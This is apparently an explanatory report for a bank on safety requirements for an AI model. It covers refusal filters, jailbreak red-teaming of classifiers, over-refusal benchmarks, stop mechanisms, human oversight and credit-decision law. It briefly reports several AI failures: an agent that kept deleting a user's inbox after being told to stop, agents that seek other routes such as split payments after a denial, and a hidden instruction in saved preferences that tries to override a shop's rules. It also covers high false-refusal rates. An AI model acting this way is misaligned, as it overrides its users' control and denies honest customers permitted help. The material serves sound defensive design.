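A filter for harmful content would have passed the chatbot's answer, because it looked like ordinary customer service. The bank therefore needs a separate rule, such as: "When a customer asks about contract terms, the assistant must show the current approved wording for that customer's product. If it finds no matching clause, it must not answer and must offer to put the customer in touch with a member of staff."

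Ordinary code can retrieve the wording, but the language model may still choose the wrong clause or add a misleading explanation. Tests should include questions whose answers differ between products, such as whether a borrower pays a fee for early repayment. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes is worth adding, but the bank shouldn't count on it to excuse a wrong answer.

### Where to build in the refusal

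The bank can prevent a harmful answer at five points.

**Data access.** If the account system releases only the logged-in customer's records, the assistant can't disclose anyone else's, however a fraudster words the request. This restriction takes engineering work on the account system and rules out some features. It fails if someone sets the permissions wrongly or logs in with a stolen password, and it doesn't stop the language model from writing harmful content from general knowledge, such as advice on forgery.

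A supplier can train a language model to refuse the most obvious harms, and the refusals add no delay. But the trained model can depend too heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, yet OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other. A bank that rents its model can rarely correct this. Even if the supplier allows extra training, the bank has to collect examples and repeat its tests.

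**Instructions.** The bank can place its own rules in the text that the model receives before every conversation. This is the cheapest method and suits limits such as the one on investment advice, but the bank has to test the assistant again after each change. The model can also misapply a rule or follow a contrary instruction hidden in other text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to offer free shipping, but a customer's saved preferences contain an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for. The model should ignore the customer's instruction, but the shop can't be certain that it will.

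An **input classifier** is a model that sorts requests into permitted and disallowed before they reach the assistant. It catches openly disallowed requests, so the assistant doesn't have to answer them. But it adds a step to every conversation, and its only input is the customer's words, so it can miss a disguised request and may block a landlord whose question resembles a forger's.

An **output classifier** is a second classifier that checks the draft answer, which is often easier to judge than the request. It can catch an investment recommendation that the customer never asked for. The customer has to wait until the check is complete. If the assistant instead displays its answer as it writes, the customer may read half of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. An output classifier can also miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the question.

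The Association of Banks in Singapore's handbook covers most of these methods under the headings of customised model design, prompt design, and filtering and control. It also lists human review of some or all outputs. If a reviewer needed one minute for each of the assistant's 1,000,000 monthly conversations, reviewing them all would take more than 16,000 hours a month, or over 100 full-time jobs, so people can review only a sample or the conversations that a classifier has flagged.

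### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of classifiers like these. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input classifier and an output classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted categories of content. A language model generated example requests and answers for each category, and the team translated, paraphrased and disguised them to make the training data more varied. Including permitted categories, such as school chemistry, was essential for limiting false refusals.

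Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for most questions in a field. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten prohibited questions. About 183 people took an active part. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for it to be usable as a product.

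The better-known figures come from a different version, which covered chemical weapons and was tested automatically. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers never targeted this version, so the 2025 results don't establish that one system could withstand human attackers while rarely refusing ordinary users.

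*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers had learned to scatter a prohibited request through harmless text, or to get answers in coded language that meant little without the question. A check that needs very little compute first screens all traffic, using calculations the language model has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier.

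People then attacked four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk flaw if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions:

| Design | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
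| One classifier for the whole exchange | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cheap internal check, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design uses much less compute than the older one but reduces refusals only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own measurements. Two of the other newer designs also refused fewer users than the final one.

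The evidence on attacks is limited despite the large number of attempts. Testers found one high-risk flaw in the final design in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. If the final design had the same flaw rate as the older one, they would have found 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The final design is probably better than the older one, but these counts don't show whether it is better than the two designs in between. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

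The bank shouldn't copy the 0.05% figure into its own requirement. Few people ask Claude about anything close to a chemical weapon, so most requests are easy to let through. At a bank, honest customers and fraudsters ask about the same payslips, transfers and identity checks. Even at Anthropic, false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

The unit also matters, because Anthropic's figure is a share of queries and a conversation can contain several. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of messages, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 0.3% of six-message conversations, or nearly 3,000 of the bank's permitted conversations each month.

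### How much a second layer adds

No single method is reliable enough for the bank, so it will probably combine several. Suppose an input filter misses 5% of disallowed requests, an output filter misses 2%, and either can block the conversation. If their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is:

5% × 2% = 0.1%

That just meets the limit, but the filters' mistakes may overlap. If both filters' rates are measured on the same requests, the combined rate can be as high as 2%, which happens when the input filter misses everything the output filter misses.

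The result can be even worse if the supplier measured the output filter's 2% miss rate on easier requests. The requests that get past the input filter are likely to be the best disguised. If the output filter misses half of them, the combined rate is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, or 125 harmful answers a month instead of 5. Only a test of both filters together would reveal this.

Sharma and colleagues tested layers of protection on a sample of prompts from their attack programme. Attacks on a model with ordinary safety training succeeded about 14% of the time. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, a large benefit but far below the 98% that the bank assumed in its multiplication.

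Layers work better when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their internal check and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the internal check with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The bank can therefore choose controls that work in different ways, such as a filter on answers and a restriction on data access, before it buys a second filter of the same type.

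Extra layers of filtering also block more honest customers. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of permitted conversations, two can block up to 0.2%, or 1,990 customers a month.

The combined error rates change if the second filter checks only what the first has flagged, as in Anthropic's cheapest design. The second filter can then clear an honest customer whom the first flagged by mistake, which reduces false refusals. But the system misses a disallowed request if either filter misses it. If the filters have miss rates of 5% and 2% and their mistakes are independent, the combined miss rate would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%. The first filter therefore has to flag far more conversations than the bank intends to refuse. The requirement should state which arrangement the bank is using.

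### Judging the answer instead of the request

A system that decides whether to refuse based on the request has to judge whether the customer is, for example, an honest landlord or a forger, often with no way of telling. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a different method, safe completions, which judges the model's answer instead. The model learns to answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse with a short reason and some alternatives.

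During training, one score measures how safe an answer is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), each from 0 to 1. The model's reward is:

r = h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score (s) of 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal can have s = 1, but its reward is small because its helpfulness score (h) is low. The reward is highest when the model helps as much as the safety policy allows. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal.

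To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had learned to refuse by request, with GPT-5, which had learned safe completions. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
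|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The matched models are the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The matched models' safety scores were close, so the main gain was in helpfulness. In a larger automated test on about 9,000 prompts, safe completions also improved safety where the user's intent was unclear. Safety declined slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although Yuan and colleagues consider the extra failures probably less serious.

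GPT-5's failures also tended to be milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Even in OpenAI's tests of its own models, reviewers rated one answer in ten unsafe. The prompts were deliberately difficult, but a bank with a 0.1% limit on unsafe answers would need other controls as well. The bank can still use the method's central idea and specify in its requirement what an answer must not contain. The model can then give the landlord general signs of forgery without including anything the forger could use.

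Partial answers don't suit every category. A vague summary of a husband's spending still breaches his privacy, and a cautious recommendation to buy shares is still a recommendation. In those cases the bank needs a firm refusal that is polite and useful. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) is a method that keeps the model's boundary for refusals but steers the response towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

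### OpenAI's new Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

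According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Model Spec adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, and drops most of the detailed style rules. OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change.

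Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. One addition, relevant to any assistant with access to other software, is that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A bank's own catalogue could easily have the same fault if it includes obvious cases like the forger but omits difficult ones like the landlord.

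A bank that rents an OpenAI model can therefore still forbid investment advice. But the revision puts more weight on what users want and less on the literal wording of instructions, so the bank would be wise to give the reason for each limit. The bank also can't use the Spec as evidence that the assistant stays within those limits, because OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

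### How many honest customers the assistant refuses

Permitted conversations outnumber disallowed ones by 199 to 1, so even a low false refusal rate affects many people. If the assistant refuses nearly all of the 5,000 disallowed requests, the monthly results are:

| False refusal rate | Permitted conversations refused | Share of all refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 | About two thirds |
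| 0.5% | 4,975 | About half |
| 0.1% | 995 | About one sixth |

At a rate of 1%, a customer the assistant refuses is probably honest. The bank therefore shouldn't freeze an account or report someone for fraud just because of a refusal. It should also check whether the assistant makes more mistakes with some customers than with others, particularly people who write in a second language.

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) measures false refusals, or over-refusal, using 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse.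 Models that refused more of its toxic comparison prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

Anthropic's more recent refusal rates, measured mostly on real traffic, range from 44% for the 2025 prototype to 0.05% for the 2026 system. A version of the 2025 classifiers that covered the same wide range of weapons as the prototype refused about 1.74%. These differences are not a simple trend, because they come partly from better methods and partly from how strictly Anthropic set each system and how many topics it covered.

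Engineers can use a set of difficult prompts to find where the boundary is wrong, and a sample of ordinary conversations to measure how many customers are affected. Sharma and colleagues allowed the 2025 classifiers to add up to 5 percentage points to the false refusal rate on OR-Bench, while the increase on real traffic was only 0.38 points. The bank needs both kinds of test, with its own examples of innocent questions about payslips, large transfers and suspected fraud.

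It also has to decide how many false refusals it will accept to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose the engineers can reduce the false refusal rate from 1% to 0.1% by making a filter less sensitive, but the change lets through 5 more harmful answers a month. The bank would help 8,955 more honest customers, or 1,791 for each extra harmful answer. That might be acceptable if the harmful answers give minor help with a payslip, but not if they disclose customers' data. The policymaker should therefore set the trade-off separately for each category before the engineers adjust the filter.

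## Requirements for stopping a system or handing over to a person

A refusal prevents an action from starting, while other safety breaks halt a system that is already acting or pass control to a person. The requirements for these breaks have to cover what the system has already done as well as what it does next. At the bank, this matters most if the assistant can also make payments.

### Emergency brakes and trading halts

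Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) argues for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. It draws on the examples of electrical circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses, and the lift brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated at the New York World's Fair in 1854, which caught the car when he cut its cable.

Under the proposal, governments would define which systems need a brake, developers would have to build one in, and operators would have to test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could apply a second brake if the one in the application failed. Microsoft gave customer service agents as an example of low-risk AI, so the proposal would not have covered the bank's assistant.

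Microsoft also considered the objection that a capable AI might get around its brakes. It replied that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude, two leading models at the time, and found them not capable enough to do so. Those tests don't show whether newer models could, so the brake has to be out of the AI's reach.

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The following year, the markets adopted rules that stop trading when prices fall by a set amount. A working group of federal regulators later explained that these planned halts were meant to replace improvised ones, which could make a crisis worse.

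The original trigger for stock market circuit breakers was a fall of 250 points, about 12% of the index in 1988. Share prices then rose until 250 points was only 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, and regulators had to raise the trigger. The modern rules use percentages. A 7% fall halted trading on 9 March 2020, as Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* reported, and there were three more halts that month. A bank that stops its assistant after "50 failed payments an hour" would have the same problem once more customers used it.

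### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

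Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak standard, because someone can know about the bias and still approve every output.

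Article 14 will probably cover the bank's loan model, but the Act doesn't list payment assistants as high-risk, so the bank would have to set its own standard for the assistant. Even for the loan model, Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it.

### What a stopping requirement must specify

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American trading firm Knight Capital caused its order router to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The firm lost more than $460 million.

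Knight's warnings weren't connected to anything that could stop its orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and didn't act on them. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, it wasn't linked to order entry, so orders continued even when the firm exceeded its limits. A requirement for stopping a system therefore needs both a measurable trigger and a mechanism that responds to it.

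The stop requirement also needs a time limit. Knight's router sent nearly 1,500 orders a second, far too fast for a person to intervene in time. If the bank's assistant made 100,000 payments a month, it would make about 137 an hour, and a stop that took half an hour to arrange would let nearly 70 more through.

The requirement should name who can stop the system and let them do so without asking permission. The stop control must also work whatever the model does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A language model receives a typed "stop" as just more text, so the bank should be able to block the assistant's payments in the account system.

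The safe state depends on what the system does. A lift is safe when it isn't moving. An assistant might be safe when it can't start a payment but can still show balances and freeze a stolen card. The bank could pause all the loan model's decisions, but applicants would have to wait. Deciding about 1,300 applications a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 28 loan officers. The bank therefore needs a queue and a limit on how long anyone waits in it.

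Stopping can also leave work half finished. When Knight stopped its orders, it held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had bet about $3.15 billion against 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. The assistant might cancel a customer's old standing order for rent and halt before setting up the new one. The requirement should specify whether the system completes an interrupted task, reverses it or passes it to staff.

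Somebody must also decide when to restart. That person shouldn't be under pressure to get the product running again, and should know what caused the halt.

Finally, the team must decide what happens if a safety check breaks. A system that "fails open" carries on without the check, while one that "fails closed" stops. Payments should fail closed, but a customer should still be able to freeze a stolen card if the fraud check crashes.

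### Circuit breakers, retries and fallbacks

In software, a "circuit breaker" is code that stops calls to a component when too many fail. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a guide for machine learning engineers, recommends circuit breakers along with time limits on every call to a model.

Suppose the account system normally rejects 1% of the assistant's payment instructions, mostly because of wrong account numbers. A breaker counts the rejections in each batch of 100 instructions. If it trips at 5 rejections, chance alone will stop payments three or four times a month. If it trips at 10, false alarms almost disappear, but a fault that makes 20% of instructions fail would typically continue for about 22 minutes instead of 11.

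The breaker counts only the errors that the account system can detect. A payment to the wrong person looks like a success, so the bank also needs a trigger based on customers' reports.

When a call fails, software often tries again, and thousands of repeated calls can overwhelm a system already under strain. SE-ML recommends limiting the number of attempts and lengthening the pause after each one. A payment may have gone through even if no reply arrives, so a second attempt could pay the landlord twice. Each payment should also have a unique reference so that the account system can reject duplicates.

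Limits on attempts are also useful for the model's own work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of an agent that fills in security questionnaires and reviews its own answers. If an answer still fails the checks after three rounds, the system ends the attempt.

A fallback is what the customer gets in place of the assistant, such as the bank's existing payments page or a member of staff. It shouldn't depend on the assistant's language model, or both could fail together.

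### If the assistant makes payments

A ban on payments makes sense while the bank can tolerate only one error a year. If the bank strictly limited the size of payments and let customers cancel them, mistakes would cost less, and it might accept 10 errors a month in 100,000 payments, or 0.01%. It would then need 30,000 test payments without an error.

IMDA treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine an agent's risk, and advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. The bank could set these limits (the amounts are only illustrations):

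| Payment | What the assistant may do | How the customer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the customer's own accounts, up to $1,000 | Make the transfer on request | Move the money back |
| To someone the customer has paid before, up to $200 | Send it after the customer confirms a summary that ordinary code has written | Cancel within an hour, while the bank holds the payment |
| To someone new, or above either limit | Fill in the form, which the customer approves on the payments page | Often impossible |
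| Any payment that the fraud check flags | Nothing, except pass the case to staff | Not needed, because no money has moved |

The account system should limit each customer's daily total as well as each payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. An assistant that can't send $1,000 might therefore send five payments of $200.

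Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes similar limits for a payroll agent in another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director approves which employee records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits.

For the assistant as a whole, the stopping requirement might be:

| Part | Requirement |
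|---|---|
| Trigger | The account system rejects 10 instructions in a batch of 100, three customers report a wrong payment within a day, or payments to other people exceed $50,000 in an hour |
| Who can stop it | The account system automatically, and anyone on the payments or fraud teams |
| Safe state | The account system accepts no payments from the assistant, but customers can still see balances and freeze cards |
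| Unfinished work | Payments on hold stay there until staff check them, and staff try to recall wrong payments that have left the bank |
| Time allowed | Five seconds from the trigger to the last accepted instruction |
| Restart | The head of payments approves it after reading a written explanation and new test results |
| Failure of the stopping mechanism | The account system rejects all payments from the assistant |

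The $50,000 limit allows for busy periods, since the 137 payments in an average hour would total $27,400 even if each were $200. A tester can set off each trigger on purpose and time the response.

### Thresholds for acting, reflecting and escalating

Some hand-overs depend on noticing that a situation is gradually going wrong, which is harder to reduce to a fixed limit. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes that engineers set the thresholds for detecting this at design time. Its method builds on the obstacle analysis in KAOS, a requirements engineering framework. An agent either acts normally, reflects and chooses a more cautious option, or hands over to a person.

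The choice depends on two signals. "Surprise" is a yes-or-no flag for an event outside the outcomes that the designers anticipated. "Regret" is meant to capture whether another available action would have been safer. An index measures it from the user's behaviour:

index = P × S ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

- P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts that the agent has sent the user.
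- S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A, where L is the user's response time divided by the expected time, R is the rate at which the user refuses, and A is the rate at which the user abandons the exchange.
- T is a "trust buffer" that starts at 1. After each action, the system multiplies it by (1 − 0.05 × index).

Below 0.6, the agent acts normally, but it might slow down or notify someone if something surprising happens. From 0.6, it must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a fail-safe mode. At 0.8, it must hand over to a person or call the emergency services.

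In the paper's example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5. With a refusal rate of 0.2 and an abandonment rate of 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the index is 0.27, so the system continues as normal. After five prompts, with T at 0.6, the index is 0.56, still just below the threshold.

If the resident's other values stayed the same, a sixth unanswered prompt would raise the index to 0.67 and a seventh to 0.80. A resident who had collapsed would therefore have to miss seven prompts before the system called for emergency help. That number depends heavily on the index's growth rate, which somebody has to choose. Almohammadi and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.15 for life-critical uses, which would raise the index to 0.92 at the fifth prompt.

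The method was tested in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. At every step, there was a 70% chance that the user would resist and a 20% chance of a surprise. In the main comparison, the sensor had frozen, so the surprise flag never came on. The full method had no silent failures, while a baseline that relied only on the sensor failed silently in 96% of runs. The full method also detected the risk after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the baseline.

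The size of that gap is unsurprising, because the simulation disabled the only signal that the baseline used. The full method's false alarm rate of zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because an alarm counted as false only if the index was below its own threshold, regardless of whether the situation was safe.

A simulation like this can still find mistakes in a design. In this one, raising the main threshold to 0.8 broke two of the method's safety rules in nearly every run, so a team could reject that setting before building anything. But the simulation can't show that real users resist 70% of the time, or that the index rises when people are in danger. At the bank, a customer who quickly confirms a payment to a fraudster would produce a low index.

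Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of seven language models on AgentHarm, a set of 208 harmful tasks for agents. It helped only the two models that already refused most of them:

| Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Five others | 0% to 6.8% | 0% to 7.4% |

According to Almohammadi and colleagues, the weaker models completed harmful tasks before the index reached its threshold. They conclude that the method can strengthen a model's safety training but not replace it.

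Even the gains are uncertain. The test used a severity score for each type of harm in place of the response time, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright, but a live system wouldn't know the type of harm in advance. All the tasks were harmful, so the test can't show how often the method would stop legitimate work. Keyword searches determined whether the five weaker models had refused, and could count "I don't have that tool" as compliance.

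### How often people catch a dangerous action

Handing over to a person helps only if that person notices the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers who supervised the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

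An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The bank's fraud specialists would probably do better, but they too could tire after 50 routine approvals.

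Yan tested 113 people without a software background. In a simulated day, they supervised an agent that took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. One of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, does little harm, but the approval rate is still 32% without it.

Another group could set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They still reported feeling in control. The comparison between the groups is less reliable than the 40.3% figure, because Yan later added people to the second group without random assignment.

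*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

Asking people to review more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test the model on people. If the bank sent 20% of the assistant's 100,000 monthly payments to staff for review, at three minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a month. Reviewing 2% would take 100 hours, and reviewers would be more likely to notice something odd.

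### Getting more from human review

The most direct improvement is to ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic's automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The bank could use a similar rule to hand a conversation to staff when the assistant keeps attempting payments that the account system rejects.

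Approval requests also work better when people can judge what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A bank customer who wants to reorganise several bills could review the whole plan before the assistant changes anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user can undo the action.

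An approval step can offer more options than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms that let people change a proposed action or redirect an agent partway through a task. It also cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. For these users, a stop button that works at any time may be more useful than another confirmation box.

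*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work. It also suggests that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving an action. At the bank, this rules out a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many payments the assistant completes.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, to ask for a written justification before high-risk decisions, and to block actions by default when the approver is unreachable. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Few overrules and fast responses may mean that reviewers approve requests without reading them, but few overrules could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

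To tell the difference, the bank can copy Anthropic's experiment and mix fake wrong payments into the reviewers' queue. The account system should be set to reject these payments whatever the reviewer decides. The bank could require reviewers to catch at least 45 of 50 fakes each month. If they catch fewer, the bank should send them fewer cases or lower the limits on what the assistant can pay.

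## What the law demands when a model decides on credit

A loan officer who reviews a declined application needs to know what lowered the applicant's score, and the applicant wants to know for a different purpose. The law deals with three audiences for an explanation of a credit model.

The applicant wants to correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. The bank's validators, who test a model independently of the people who built it, want to know whether it predicts repayment for sound reasons and where it is likely to fail. The supervisor wants evidence that the bank understands its model and obeys the law. "Length of employment" may be enough as a reason for an applicant, but a validator learns almost nothing from it. The validator might find a chart showing how 300 inputs affect the score more useful, though it could baffle the applicant.

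In the United States, the law sets a bank's duties to the applicant, but most of what supervisors have written about explaining models to validators and examiners is guidance. EU law sets binding duties to all three, though some don't apply yet.

### What an American lender must tell a declined applicant

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require creditors to give reasons for any adverse action, which includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires creditors to state the specific, principal reasons. A bank does not comply if it tells applicants only that they failed its internal standards or missed its qualifying score.

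The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes official interpretations of it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the ones that matter most for a scoring model:

- The reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
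- It must disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see the connection with repayment. The official example is the age of the applicant's car.
- It doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The last point makes the American duty narrower than people often assume. In its letter, a bank can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying whether it wanted two years or ten. The law requires the reason to be true, but the applicant may still not know what to do about it.

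Lenders usually pick the wording from a list of reason codes, which are short standard statements of the main factors behind an adverse action. Regulation B's sample forms include such a list. If the real factor isn't on the form, the lender must change the list rather than tick the closest reason. The listed reasons may not cover newer kinds of data. Suppose the bank's model gives weight to how often an applicant's account balance falls below $50. "Insufficient income" sounds similar, but it would be false for someone with a good salary who spends it quickly. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that applicants may not expect data from outside their application or credit file to count against them, so specific reasons matter more when a complex algorithm uses such data.

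The reasons must also come from whoever made the decision, so the law requires loan officers to record their own reasons for the letter.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. It must name the company that supplied the report and tell applicants that they can get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

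Those key factors explain the bureau's score, not the bank's decision, so they don't satisfy ECOA. Suppose a bureau marks an applicant down for high card balances and an old missed payment. The bank's model uses the bureau's score but declines the applicant mainly because of a large car loan and a new job. The letter needs to list both the bureau's factors and the bank's reasons, and label them clearly so that the applicant doesn't pay off the cards and apply again with the same car loan.

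An applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a record. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. The bank must name the reporting company if one sold it the history, but there is no company to name if the bank worked out the rent from statements the applicant uploaded. The loan system therefore has to store the source of every input as well as its value, and sources are difficult to add once several feeds have been merged into one table.

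Three other details of Regulation B affect the design:

The bank generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. Holding a letter until its reasons are confirmed, as the bank requires, could make the bank miss that deadline, so the hold needs a time limit. For instance, a loan officer could take over the application after ten days and decide it afresh.

**Records.** A lender must keep applications and notices for 25 months. At 12,000 declines a month, the bank will hold 300,000 sets of reasons at any time. It should be able to show which version of the model produced each one.

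An honest clerical or electronic error in a notice isn't a violation if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it and corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. If the letter software uses last week's table of reasons, a bank that had required and tested a version check has a much better defence than one that hadn't considered the risk.

### The withdrawn circular

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB considered lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a decision. It concluded that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. It added that the law does not permit lenders to use a complex algorithm if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons.

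On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. A product manager may conclude from this that lenders no longer have to explain what their models do.

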